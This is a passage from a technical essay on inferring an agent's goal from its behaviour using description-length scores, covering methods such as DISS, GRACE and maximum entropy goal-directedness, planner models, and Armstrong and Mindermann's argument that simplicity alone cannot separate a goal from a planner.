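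DISS adds the new label to the earlier ones, and a solver lists the 20 smallest automata consistent with them all. DISS samples one of these, favouring smaller ones, and repeats the process. It sometimes accepts a guess with a worse score to avoid getting stuck, and every ten iterations it returns to one of the better guesses so far.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the 8 by 8 grid with a planning horizon of 15 steps. In one experiment, the algorithm received two complete demonstrations, not labelled as successes or failures, and could propose any automaton over the four tile colours. In another, it received one unfinished demonstration and the information that the task included avoiding lava and reaching a recharging tile.

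They compared DISS with two baselines. One went through automata in order of size. The other was DISS itself, except that it chose at random which step to revise. DISS found better-scoring tasks in fewer iterations than either baseline in both experiments, and with the single demonstration it needed fewer than six iterations to find a probable task. It was also faster in seconds:

| Experiment | DISS | Enumeration by size | Random step |
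|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete demonstrations | 542 s | 617 s | 764 s |
| One unfinished demonstration | 353 s | 820 s | 464 s |

In both experiments, the best task included the rule about drying off. This is encouraging for such small records, but both experiments used the same grid and the same true task.

The automata that DISS found differed slightly from the true task in which tiles they allowed the agent to visit after it reached a particular kind of tile. Because of the grid's layout and the 15-step limit, the agent in effect stopped once it got there, so tasks with different rules for what could happen next predicted the same behaviour, and many had exactly the same score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues conclude that demonstrations cannot separate tasks whose policies are very similar in the available environment without a strong prior or other information.

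They also made two choices about language that are not part of the size formula. They deleted white tiles from the sequences and merged repeated colours, so three water tiles in a row became one. This rules out any task that depends on counting consecutive tiles, whatever its description length. They report that the random baseline needed both simplifications to work.

The units in the score are also slightly inconsistent. Size is in bits, but surprise uses natural logarithms and so is in nats. Since a nat is about 1.44 bits, a pure code would need θ = 1.44, but both experiments used θ = 1. A transition that takes 6 bits to state must therefore reduce surprise by 6 nats, or about 8.7 bits, to be worth adding. As a result, DISS underweights errors relative to a pure code and favours shorter tasks. The mismatch may be smaller in practice, because the size formula Lauffer and colleagues give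 for their version also uses natural logarithms, although they describe the score as being in bits.

### A second language for the same demonstrations

Lauffer and colleagues reran DISS on the same grid example with a different hypothesis language. They wrote a task as a set of small automata so that each could hold one rule. The agent's path must be accepted by every automaton in the set. A task's length is the sum of its automata's lengths, minus the bits saved by stating shared information, such as the number of colours, only once.

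This can make some goals much simpler. In another of their examples, an agent has to see one colour before a second and, independently, a third before a fourth. Two small automata can express this goal, but a single automaton needs nine states to track every combination of progress on the two rules.

On the grid, the new language recovered the true task exactly, where the single automaton had allowed a visit that the true task forbids. The search took about as long as before. The demonstrations did not show whether that visit was forbidden, so the new language must have settled it by giving the true task a shorter description than its rivals. This worked because the experimenters had built the task out of separate rules, so the result does not prove that sets of rules are the better language. For a trained network, the observer does not know in advance whether the goal has that structure.

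### Rewards over states

Most research on inferring goals from behaviour represents a goal as a reward function over states. For a small game, this could be a table with one entry per state. A shorter version is a weighted sum of a few features, such as "on lava" or "at a recharging tile". Each weight takes bits to state, and a more precise weight takes more.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, show that such a goal can transfer badly. They learned a reward from demonstrations of an agent that avoided lava and went to recharge, using three features: lava, recharging tile, and whether the agent was wet. An agent maximising this reward behaved correctly in the original grid. They then removed one recharging tile and changed nothing else. The path with the highest reward now went through the lava, because later rewards counted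 for less, so a shortcut could outweigh the penalty.

A yes-or-no task such as "recharge without touching lava" does not allow this trade, because any path through lava fails. Yes-or-no tasks can also express a rule about the order of events without extra features, while a reward on single states can do so only if someone adds the relevant history to the state. However, they cannot directly express a goal that is a matter of degree, such as "run as fast as possible". Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues suggest that such a goal can often be recast as a yes-or-no task. If a runner might lose the race at any moment, "win the race" also leads to running as fast as possible.

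### Goals as programs

A program can express both kinds of goal. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives examples of expert and random play and writes reward functions in Python that should give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others. An evolutionary search keeps the best programs, and the language model revises them using the states they scored incorrectly.

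In BabyAI, a set of simulated grid-world tasks, GRACE needed eight expert demonstrations per task to recover rewards that ranked every expert state above every negative one. Agents trained on these rewards often did as well as agents trained on the true reward. On a task of going to a red ball, both succeeded every time, while a standard imitation method with 2,000 demonstrations succeeded 35 per cent of the time. On a new task of opening a matching door, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 35 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for the true reward. GRACE also struggles when the reward has to work directly from pixels, which are what a CoinRun agent sees.

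GRACE's measure of quality has no term for program length, so it is not a two-part score. A program that listed all the expert's states in the training examples could fit those examples perfectly without a penalty for its length. Sapora and colleagues check for this by testing programs on demonstrations that the search has not seen. This works when the new demonstrations differ in a way that reveals the error, but more CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right would not expose a program that rewards reaching the end of the level instead of the coin.

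Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, offer a different replacement for length. They asked people to invent games in a simulation of a child's bedroom and translated 98 of the games into a programming language designed for the purpose. A typical game might award points for throwing balls into a bin. The five most common structures in the programs made up almost half of all occurrences, while half of the distinct structures appeared only once. A code fitted to these games would give short codewords to the common structures, as the four-action code gave its shortest codeword to "right".

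Davidson and colleagues measured how human-like a game was with a weighted sum of 89 features, and learned the weights by comparing real games with randomly corrupted versions. The features included program size and whether parts of the goal were redundant or unrelated. Generating games from the grammar's probabilities alone worked much worse. This suggests that length under a hand-written grammar is a weak guide to which goals people have.

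They propose using their programs as a prior for inferring someone's goal from behaviour. Using their measure as a codelength would first require converting it into probabilities that sum to at most 1 over all programs. There is also less reason to expect human-like goals from a network trained on CoinRun than from a person in a room full of toys.

### Plain English

An observer could avoid designing a grammar by stating goals in English and using a language model to calculate how many bits each sentence takes. The model assigns a probability to each successive word, and the product is the probability of the sentence. If "reach the coin" has probability 1/1,000 after the words "The agent's goal is to", then stating the goal takes about 10 bits. Ordinary words like "coin" would take few bits without anyone having to define them in pixels.

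However, the length would depend on the model and the prompt. A prompt that mentioned coins would shorten the goal's description, and so might training text about CoinRun. Paraphrases such as "reach the coin", "get to the coin" and "touch the coin" also split the probability of nearly the same idea, so each has a longer description than the idea needs. The observer would need to add their probabilities together. Someone must also turn the English into predictions and decide, for instance, whether passing just above the coin counts as reaching it.

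*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to DISS, uses English to narrow down the automata that DISS considers, but the score still measures the length of the automaton, not of the English. It gives a language model an English description of the task and asks whether particular sequences of tiles would be acceptable. The model can answer yes, no or unsure. When asked to write an automaton directly, the language model produced one with a seemingly random structure.

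With no questions allowed, the search did not find a task that scored as well as the true one within the set number of iterations, and scores tended to improve as more questions were allowed. Even when the English description contained every rule, DISS needed 5 to 15 rounds of comparison with the demonstrations to find a good automaton.

### Short descriptions across environments

Michele Campolo, a contributor to the Alignment Forum series *Toying With Goal-Directedness* (adamShimi, 2020), proposed that a short description is also a sign that an agent has a goal at all. For example, a policy for escaping from a maze can be written as a table with one action for each observation, but the table gets longer as the maze gets larger. The description "pursue a reward for reaching the exit" stays the same length in every maze, provided that it can refer to the maze and to a general procedure for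 finding good policies.

This works only if the reward is short. A reward that gave an arbitrary number to every square would be about as long as the table, and any policy can result from some reward if the reward may encode the whole policy. On Campolo's account, an agent is goal-directed to the extent that a short rule for assigning rewards accounts for what it does across many environments.

One commenter objected that "always do action A" is an extremely short description of a policy that nobody would call goal-directed. Campolo agreed, mainly because such an agent does nothing to make sure it can keep doing A when something gets in the way. A second commenter suggested that this "goal" is too local because it concerns only the agent's own output. Campolo thought that locality helped distinguish this case, but did not accept that a goal with a short description has to be about the outside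 world.

Another commenter asked which description counts for a chess program whose rule for recognising checkmate takes 100 bytes, whose training code takes 50,000, and whose trained network takes a billion. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the training code can serve as a description of the network, however long the training took. In a two-part score with a shared planner, only the rule for checkmate counts towards the length of the goal, but the score also includes the length of the corrections needed wherever the planner's moves differ from the network's.

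These corrections also help with the objection about action A. "Always press right" is about as short as "move right", but an agent that followed it would fall into the first pit. A CoinRun agent that jumps over pits and saws on its way to the end of the level departs from the rule at every jump, and each departure adds bits. The objection has more force in a flat, empty level, where the two descriptions predict the same actions, so a rule with no goal in it explains the behaviour just as well.

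## The planner that turns a goal into predicted actions

The worked example used a simple planner, which picks one best action and treats all the others as equally likely mistakes. But most agents make some mistakes much more often than others. At the edge of a pit, for example, a CoinRun agent may often wait too long but rarely walk straight in. The planner determines how many bits each of these mistakes adds to the score, so changing the planner can change which goal scores best.

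### Four planners

The usual planners start by calculating how good each action is for the proposed goal. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts perfectly from then on. The Bellman equation defines this value one step at a time:

Q(s, a) = E[r + max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and E averages over the possible next states.

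An optimal planner gives all the probability to the action with the highest value, or divides it evenly if several actions tie, so a single mistake rules the goal out. The epsilon-greedy planner from the worked example allows for mistakes at a rate ε.

A Boltzmann planner gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where β is the rationality parameter, so it predicts serious mistakes less often than mild ones. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the predictions approach those of the optimal planner.

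Suppose that at the edge of a pit, jumping has a value of 1, waiting 0.9, going left 0.8, and going right, into the pit, 0. The two noisy planners then encode the same actions very differently:

| Action | Value | Bits, epsilon-greedy with ε = 5% | Bits, Boltzmann with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Left | 0.8 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Right | 0 | 5.9 | 15.0 |

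The Boltzmann planner suits an agent that often hesitates, and the epsilon-greedy planner suits one that now and then presses a random button.

A Boltzmann planner assumes that the agent judges each action as if it will make no mistakes afterwards. The maximum-causal-entropy planner drops this assumption. It uses the same formula for probabilities, but calculates values with a "soft" version of the Bellman equation:

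Q_soft(s, a) = E[r + (1/β) ln Σ e^(βQ_soft(s′, a′))].

The sum is over the next actions a′, and at the last step the value is the expected reward. The planner in DISS is a special case where only completing the task gives reward.

The Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy planners can differ when one route offers more ways to succeed than another. Suppose that going left leads to a room where one of four actions gets the coin, while going right leads to a room where all four do. A perfect agent gets the coin either way, so a Boltzmann planner gives each direction a probability of one half. With a reward of 1 for the coin and β = 2, the maximum-causal-entropy planner gives going right a probability of 74 per cent, because more of the actions in that room get the coin.

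### Paying for the rationality parameter

If an observer picks β from the record to make the agent's actions as probable as possible, the score has to include the bits needed to state β, because a reader could not decode the actions without it.

The observer can write β down, using more decimal places for a longer record. This usually takes about half of log₂ n bits for a record of n steps, or about 4 bits for 300 steps. Alternatively, the observer can average over β, as Orseau and colleagues do with ε. If the observer lists 16 possible values in advance and weights them equally, the record's average probability is at least a sixteenth of its highest probability under any listed value, so the codelength is at most 4 bits longer than with the best value on the list.

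When two goals each have their own β, encoding it adds about the same length to both descriptions, so the added length nearly cancels in the comparison. It makes more difference against a rival that has no such parameter, such as uniform guessing.

Averaging over β also requires a common scale for rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a fixed list of β values could favour a goal that gives 10 for the coin over one that gives 1, even though the two goals are the same. The observer can prevent this by rescaling each goal before choosing the list, for example so that the worst attainable total is 0 and the best is 1.

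### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which uses the maximum-causal-entropy planner to measure how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour.

For each average reward that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves exactly that average. This covers every level of competence without assuming anything else about the agent. If the agent sees the full state, these policies are the ones that the soft Bellman equation produces, with one value of β for each level of reward. MEG compares the best predictor among them with uniform guessing:

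MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/A))].

In this formula, π_β(a | s) is the probability the planner gives to the agent's action, A is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the steps of an episode, and E averages over episodes of the agent's own play. The best β is easy to find because the fit has a single peak. At that peak, the planner's policy would earn the same average reward as the agent.

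Their first example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The reward is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2, which makes the planner predict the same 80 per cent. The average log probability of the mouse's choice is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

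In bits, the two results are 0.28 and 1. Over 100 trials, an observer who knows the goal and the best β can encode the first mouse's choices in about 72 bits instead of 100. MEG is thus the saving in L(D|H) per episode. It does not count the bits needed to encode β, or any of L(H).

A method that doesn't penalise long goal descriptions needs another way to rule out a goal that merely copies the policy. MacDermott and colleagues do this by restricting which variables a goal may refer to. If goals could refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, so in their experiments goals refer only to states. They mention penalising complex goals as an alternative.

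Multiplying every reward by the same non-zero number does not change MEG, because the search over β compensates. With β fixed at 1, the planner's predictions do change. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log probability is −0.13 under the original reward and −0.018 when the reward is doubled, though the goal is the same. MEG is zero for any goal that the agent cannot affect.

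### When a narrower goal fits better

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping on a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows it one extra square up. The reward is 10 on a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated an optimal policy for each version. They then measured MEG for the true reward, and for the best reward that a small neural network could find:

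| Goal squares | MEG, true reward | MEG, learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With one goal square, the learned reward fitted slightly worse than the true one, presumably because the search does not always find the best network. With a larger goal, the learned reward fitted much better than the true one. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its path more precisely. Under the true reward, more behaviours scored well, so the planner spread its probability over them.

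Counting description length would penalise the learned reward for all its network weights, but it would not necessarily favour the wide goal. With four goal squares, the learned reward saves 16.5 nats (about 24 bits) more per episode than the wide goal, while naming one square out of 40 takes only 5.3 bits. If a short goal that names the nearest squares fits about as well as the network does, its total description becomes shorter than the wide goal's within one episode. The narrow goal is then the better summary of the agent's behaviour on this grid, even though MacDermott and colleagues built the policy from the wide one. However, the narrow goal could predict badly on a grid without those squares.

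### Negative rationality

MacDermott and colleagues also allow β to be negative, so that the planner gives worse actions a higher probability. A reward of −1 for the coin with β = −5 produces exactly the same predictions as a reward of +1 with β = 5. "Avoid the coin" with β = −5 therefore fits any record as well as "reach the coin" with β = 5, and the comparison between them depends only on the length of their wording.

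MacDermott and colleagues accept that an agent doing as badly as possible at a goal scores as high as one doing as well as possible, since neither result is likely to be an accident. They suggest giving a negative score to agents that do worse than random. An observer who wants to identify the agent's goal can require β to be at least zero, much as the observer in the worked example could exclude error rates worse than chance.

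### What goes wrong when the planner is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and it depends on the same planners. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which wrong assumptions about the planner still lead to a reward with the right optimal policies. None do when the assumed planner is optimal, many kinds do when it is Boltzmann, and the maximum-causal-entropy planner falls between the two.

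*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a stricter test, in which the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly. Inference with the maximum-causal-entropy planner still passes this test if the weight on randomness, which corresponds to 1/β, is wrong, but not if there is any other mistake about the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very mild mistake about the planner can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

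Those results concern a search through all possible reward functions. A comparison between two short goals is probably less fragile, because a lead of a hundred bits can survive a modest change in the planner. A larger error in the planner could still reverse the result.

In CliffWorld, for example, the optimal policy for one goal square had a MEG of 37.8 under the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues also tested a policy that acted at random 10 per cent of the time, and its MEG under the true reward was only 2.4, probably because the random moves sometimes took the agent onto the cliff. The planner predicts that such bad mistakes are extremely rare unless β is low, and a low β makes all its other predictions vague. The neural network found a reward with a MEG of 26.1 for the partly random policy, so a goal the agent did not have scored about 34 bits per episode higher than its true goal.

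Weak skill can mislead an observer in a similar way. Suppose an agent pursues the coin but climbs badly, and the test levels put many coins on high platforms. "Reach the coin" predicts jumps that the agent keeps failing to make, while "move right" predicts an easy run along the floor. The failed jumps count against "reach the coin", although they reflect the agent's ability. A lower β helps only partly, because it also weakens the predictions on easy stretches, where the agent is reliable.

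### One failure repeated a hundred times

The codes used so far treat each error as independent once the error rate is known. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is unrealistic. In its repeat of the moved-coin experiment, the agent reached the right-hand wall of one level and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent.

"Reach the coin" predicts that the agent will turn back, so each step it stays at the wall is an error. Each error adds about 5.83 extra bits under the 5 per cent code, and 100 such steps add 583 bits. But the network receives similar images at each step and responds similarly, so the hundredth step provides almost no evidence beyond the first few.

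In this case the score exaggerates a conclusion that is probably right, but it can also reverse such a conclusion. When the agent in the worked example seeks the coin, "reach the coin" leads by about 192 bits on the shifted steps under this code. If the same agent then got caught under a ledge and pressed right for 100 steps, as "move right" predicts, "reach the coin" would end up about 390 bits behind.

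Averaging over the error rate reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If an observer adds the 100 stuck steps to the 200 training steps and uses one unknown rate for all of them, the single failure still adds about 378 bits.

An observer could instead use a code that assigns a high probability to repeated errors. Starting a run of errors would take 5.9 bits, and each repetition of the same wrong action, at a probability of 95 per cent, would take 0.07 bits. The 100 steps at the ledge would then take about 13 bits. But repeated errors would take just as few bits if the agent were steadily pursuing a different goal. If the 37 steps on which "reach the coin" wrongly predicted the agent's move in the original example were one continuous run to the right, they would take under 9 bits. The observer cannot tell from a single run of errors whether an agent is stuck or has another goal, and so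 needs runs from many separate levels.

Scoring whole episodes accounts for this. The observer records one outcome per level, such as whether the agent turned back after passing the coin. With a 5 per cent error rate, a level on which two goals predict opposite outcomes moves the score by log₂ 19, or about 4.2 bits, however long the agent stays at the wall. A lead of 113 bits requires about 27 such levels.

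The choice of outcome matters. Armstrong and colleagues found that their agent collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of 50,000 levels, while a baseline that just cycled through three rightward moves collected it in 55.5 per cent. Whether the agent got the coin is therefore weak evidence of whether it was seeking it, and the behaviour at the wall was much more informative.

A cruder remedy is to multiply L(D|H) by a weight below 1. If ten consecutive steps contain about as much information as one independent step, a weight of 0.1 is reasonable, and it reduces the worked example's 112-bit lead on the shifted steps to about 11 bits. DISS mixes bits and nats, which has a similar effect to a weight of about 0.7. Down-weighting is easy and makes overconfidence less likely, but it discounts real decisions as heavily as repetitions.

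### Planners with limited search

Both remedies adjust the code after the planner has made a bad prediction. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead changes the planner, placing the randomness in how the agent plans rather than in each action.

The modelled agent draws a random limit on how many states it will examine. It then searches for a route to the goal, usually but not always exploring the most promising states first. When it reaches the limit, it stops searching and follows the partial plan it has found. It plans again only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. A shortsighted plan may produce a long detour, but the observer needs extra bits to encode only one unlikely plan instead of many unlikely actions.

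The observer does not see the plans, so the probability of the actions is a sum over all the plans that could have led to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues estimate it by keeping a set of guesses about the goal and plan, extending each as new observations arrive, and giving more weight to those that match the observations.

In one test, an agent in a maze picked up a key, then turned back for another key that it needed to reach a blue gem. With the limited-search planner, the inferred goal switched to the blue gem once the agent turned back. A Boltzmann planner kept giving a high probability to a yellow gem, because it treats undoing an earlier move as fairly likely noise. On this run, the limited-search planner's inferences correlated at 0.99 with eight people's judgments, against 0.80 for the Boltzmann planner. Over ten runs, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.51.

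Human-like judgments can be wrong, and the accuracy results are less one-sided. After three quarters of each maze run, the limited-search method ranked the true goal first 74 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann method given all the test paths in advance did so 80 per cent of the time. Without those paths, the Boltzmann calculation did not converge, and its accuracy was 33 per cent, no better than chance. Much of the limited-search method's practical advantage therefore comes from needing less computation.

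The new planner can also be wrong. In the maze, the method was right 79 per cent of the time with paths from five human players, but only 58 per cent with agents that followed a Boltzmann policy. The planner also wouldn't fully solve the problem at the wall. If the plan has the agent move and the wall stops it, the modelled agent plans again on the next step, so 100 failed moves could again count as many separate failures. A CoinRun network also may not search for plans at all.

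### Learning the planner from demonstrations

If no standard planner matches the agent, an observer can learn one from examples. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate policy for each candidate goal to imitate demonstrations of agents pursuing that goal. Given part of a new path, it chooses the goal whose policy matches the path most closely. Any habits or weaknesses in the demonstrations become part of the prediction.

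Performance was measured with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when every classification is right. In a small grid with two goals, where the agent was given a consistent preference among equally short routes, GRAIL scored 1 after seeing 20 to 40 per cent of each path. A baseline that learned how to reach each goal by reinforcement learning scored between 0.3 and 0.5, because it had no way to learn the preference.

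Elhadad and colleagues also inserted pointless turns before each of the agent's actions. With six possible goals and 30 per cent of the path visible, GRAIL's simplest version scored 0.84 and the baseline scored 0.57. On a simulated robot arm with noisy movements, GRAIL beat another baseline by as much as 0.4. When the agent in the grid took the shortest path without any quirks, the first baseline often did slightly better than GRAIL. For example, with two goals and 30 per cent of the path visible, it scored 1 and GRAIL scored 0.93 to 0.96.

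The main obstacle is that GRAIL needs demonstrations labelled with the right goal, and the observer does not know the goal of a trained CoinRun agent. One could instead train reference agents, some rewarded for coins in random places and others for reaching the right-hand wall, and give them about as much training as the agent under study. They would probably share many of that agent's weaknesses at jumping.

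Even then, the results would not fit directly into a two-part score, because GRAIL measures the average squared difference between predicted and actual actions, which an observer would have to convert into probabilities. A separate network for each goal also takes many bits to describe, even if the goal has a short label such as "reach the coin". These bits no longer cancel automatically, as they do with a shared planner.

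### Comparing the agent with random policies

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a score with no model of mistakes at all. It asks how many random policies would do at least as well at the goal as the agent did. In the form given in *PreDCA*, an informal account of Kosoy's wider alignment proposal, the probability of a goal is proportional to 2^(−K) divided by that share, where K is the length of the shortest program for the goal. Taking the negative logarithm gives a score in bits:

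score = K + log₂(share of random policies that do at least as well).

As before, a lower score is better. If only one policy in a million does as well as the agent, the second term lowers the score by about 20 bits. A hundred steps stuck at a wall affect the score only if they make the agent perform worse.

The result depends on how the observer draws the random policies. A commenter on *PreDCA* pointed out that if every sequence of actions is equally likely, the best goal may be to behave exactly as the agent does. Suppose an agent's policy takes 300 bits to describe, and the agent acts for 200 steps with four actions available at each. Only one sequence in 2^400 matches the agent's exactly, so the imitation goal scores 300 − 400 = −100. If one sequence in 2^50 reaches the coin as reliably as the agent does, "reach the coin" scores 4 − 50 = −46 and loses, since lower scores are better. Under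 the two-part score, imitation would lose easily, because stating it takes 300 bits, while the total for "reach the coin" on the training steps is 81.8.

The proposed solution is to draw short policies more often than long ones. A policy that takes 300 bits to describe then has a probability of about 2^(−300), so the imitation goal can gain at most about 300 bits from the second term, which cancels the 300 bits needed to state the goal. A short goal scores well below zero only if short policies cannot achieve it as well as the agent does.

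Kosoy develops the idea further in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which describes a search for a goal and a set of prior beliefs that together explain a policy. Including beliefs could help with an agent that runs right because it expects to find an unseen coin there. It is not yet clear when such a search has a unique answer. Kosoy conjectured that two goals for which the same policy is ideal must be nearly equivalent, but later noted that the conjecture is false as stated. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy expects the version that ignores limits on computation to be only a toy model.

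Judging the agent only by its results also throws away evidence that the two-part score uses. An agent that chases the coin across a level and dies one step short gets no credit for the chase, since nearly every random policy does at least as well as failing. This approach is also difficult in practice, because if policies succeed once in 2^50 attempts, an observer sampling them blindly would need about a quadrillion tries to find one success.

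## Whether simplicity can separate a goal from a planner

In every comparison so far, the observer chose the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer can't avoid this choice by considering every possible pair of planner and goal and preferring the shortest pair that reproduces the behaviour. They wrote about people, whose biases make any simple planner wrong, but their theorems apply to any agent with a fixed policy.

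### Three pairs that fit any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in every possible situation. For a CoinRun agent, this includes what it would do in every level with the coin moved. A planner-goal pair is compatible with the policy if the planner, given the goal, outputs exactly that policy. For any goal and any policy, some planner turns that goal into that policy, so compatibility alone rules out no goal.

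More test environments can't help, because the observer already knows what the agent would do in them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) assumes that the agent is optimal. Under that assumption, some rewards, such as a reward and the same reward doubled, remain indistinguishable whatever the observer sees, but more environments can separate others. If the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, even a complete set of environments is not enough.

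This matters if a machine will act on the goal it infers for a person. If every goal remains possible, then whatever the machine does, its loss under some goal is at least half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

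| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Ignores its goal and always follows the policy | Every outcome scores 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise |

The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both signs reversed, so the two negatives cancel.

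All three pairs in the table are nearly as short as any compatible pair can be. Running the shortest compatible pair's planner on its goal produces the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three. Each is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair, where c is the length of those extra instructions. They are short in an ordinary programming language, since the greedy planner is a loop over the actions and the empty goal is a constant. Because c depends on the language, Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to languages they call reasonable, in which c is small.

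A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that the draft gave no upper limit for the constant. If the constant were 100 bits, something like 2^100 pairs could be "nearly as short as the shortest", and being one of them would mean little. The reviewer still expected the main conclusion to hold.

Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the degenerate pairs. A planner that ignores its goal runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it must run the policy once for each action, but a planner that can read the goal's source code can avoid the repeated runs.

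Reversing signs causes a separate problem, and negative rationality was one case of it. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of its goal before planning. Then −p with goal −R produces the same policy as p with goal R. An agent that is good at reaching coins can also be described as one that wants to avoid coins and plans backwards. The flip adds only a few bits to the description, so every pair is almost the same length as its opposite. This is the firmest part of the argument, because it holds whichever pair is shortest.

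### Whether the reasonable pair is longer

The theorems show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the pair we would want is further from it, and they give three informal arguments for this.

First, a reasonable account of a person has to quantify every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the account has to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and one person may change their mind after hearing an argument. Choosing one account therefore takes information that the policy doesn't contain. Finally, people have long tried to derive preferences from behaviour and have found no simple method.

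These arguments make it likely that the reasonable pair is complicated. But a human policy is also complicated, so the pair should be compared with the shortest program for that policy. That program may work by applying a reasonable planner to a reasonable goal, and the theorems don't rule this out. If it does, the reasonable pair is the shortest of all, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they need the extra instructions.

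The best counter-argument is that a reasonable pair contains information about a person's mistakes as well as their policy, since one can use it to calculate how badly each decision serves the person's goal. This calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the person never makes a mistake under the empty goal or the greedy planner, and every action is equally mistaken under the anti-greedy planner. A program that gives both the policy and a detailed account of the mistakes should be longer than one that gives only the policy, unless there is a simple way to derive the mistakes from the policy. The argument is plausible for people, but it isn't a proof. Whether the argument holds also matters less than it seems, because even if the reasonable pair were the shortest, its sign-reversed opposite would be only a few bits longer.

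### The comparison with physics

Another reply is that the same argument would count against Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions, and this division has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be empty and the law could be "everything that in fact happens, happens". Or the initial conditions could contain the whole history of the universe, with laws that do nothing. Both versions are about as short as the shortest description of that history, yet few people conclude that the razor is useless in physics.

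A physical law applies to new conditions at every moment, so a short law saves bits repeatedly, and physicists can set up new conditions to test it. Someone observing a person, however, sees only one policy, produced by one planner with one goal, and can't give the planner a different goal to see how it responds.

The purpose of the division also matters. Any division that fits, even a degenerate one, is enough to predict events or behaviour, but counterfactual questions are harder. If the law is "everything that in fact happens, happens", changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so dropping a lit match into a petrol tank would have been harmless. Similarly, to work out what someone would do if they reasoned better, we have to change the planner and keep the goal, and an empty goal gives no guidance. Someone who accepts the comparison could therefore conclude that physics, too, needs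 more than simplicity and fit.

Excluding the three pairs in the table by name takes about two bits of information, but similar pairs remain. One that Armstrong and Mindermann describe uses a simple rule to divide all situations into two groups. In one group the planner ignores its goal, and in the other it greedily obeys a goal that copies the policy. Excluding this pair takes another rule, and excluding the next takes one more. An observer who keeps adding rules ends up specifying the intended pair by hand.

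### Which assumptions help

A general rule about planners can do better than a list of exceptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested several such rules in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated agents that moved around small grids. The agents had biases such as shortsightedness or overconfidence, and a neural network had to learn both how they planned and what their goals were.

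Requiring the agent to plan the same way in every task was not enough to separate its goal from its planner, because it could still be minimising the negative of its true reward in all of them. Shah and colleagues therefore added one of two assumptions: that the agent was close to optimal, or that the neural network learning the planner was given the true reward for some of the tasks. Learning the planner could then work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated a planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent was usually the better choice.

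Armstrong's later post, *Learning human preferences* (2020), rejects the reading that behaviour tells us nothing about preferences. A few labelled examples of preferences and biases might be enough for an algorithm to interpret everything else people have written about them. Or the two might be so entangled in the brain that the algorithm's categories fail outside the labelled examples, in which case a smarter algorithm would fail too. Researchers often cite the 2018 result in a broader form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, take it to show that preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, which is accurate if "alone" means without even a modest assumption about the planner.

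### "Coin" against "right" with a fixed planner

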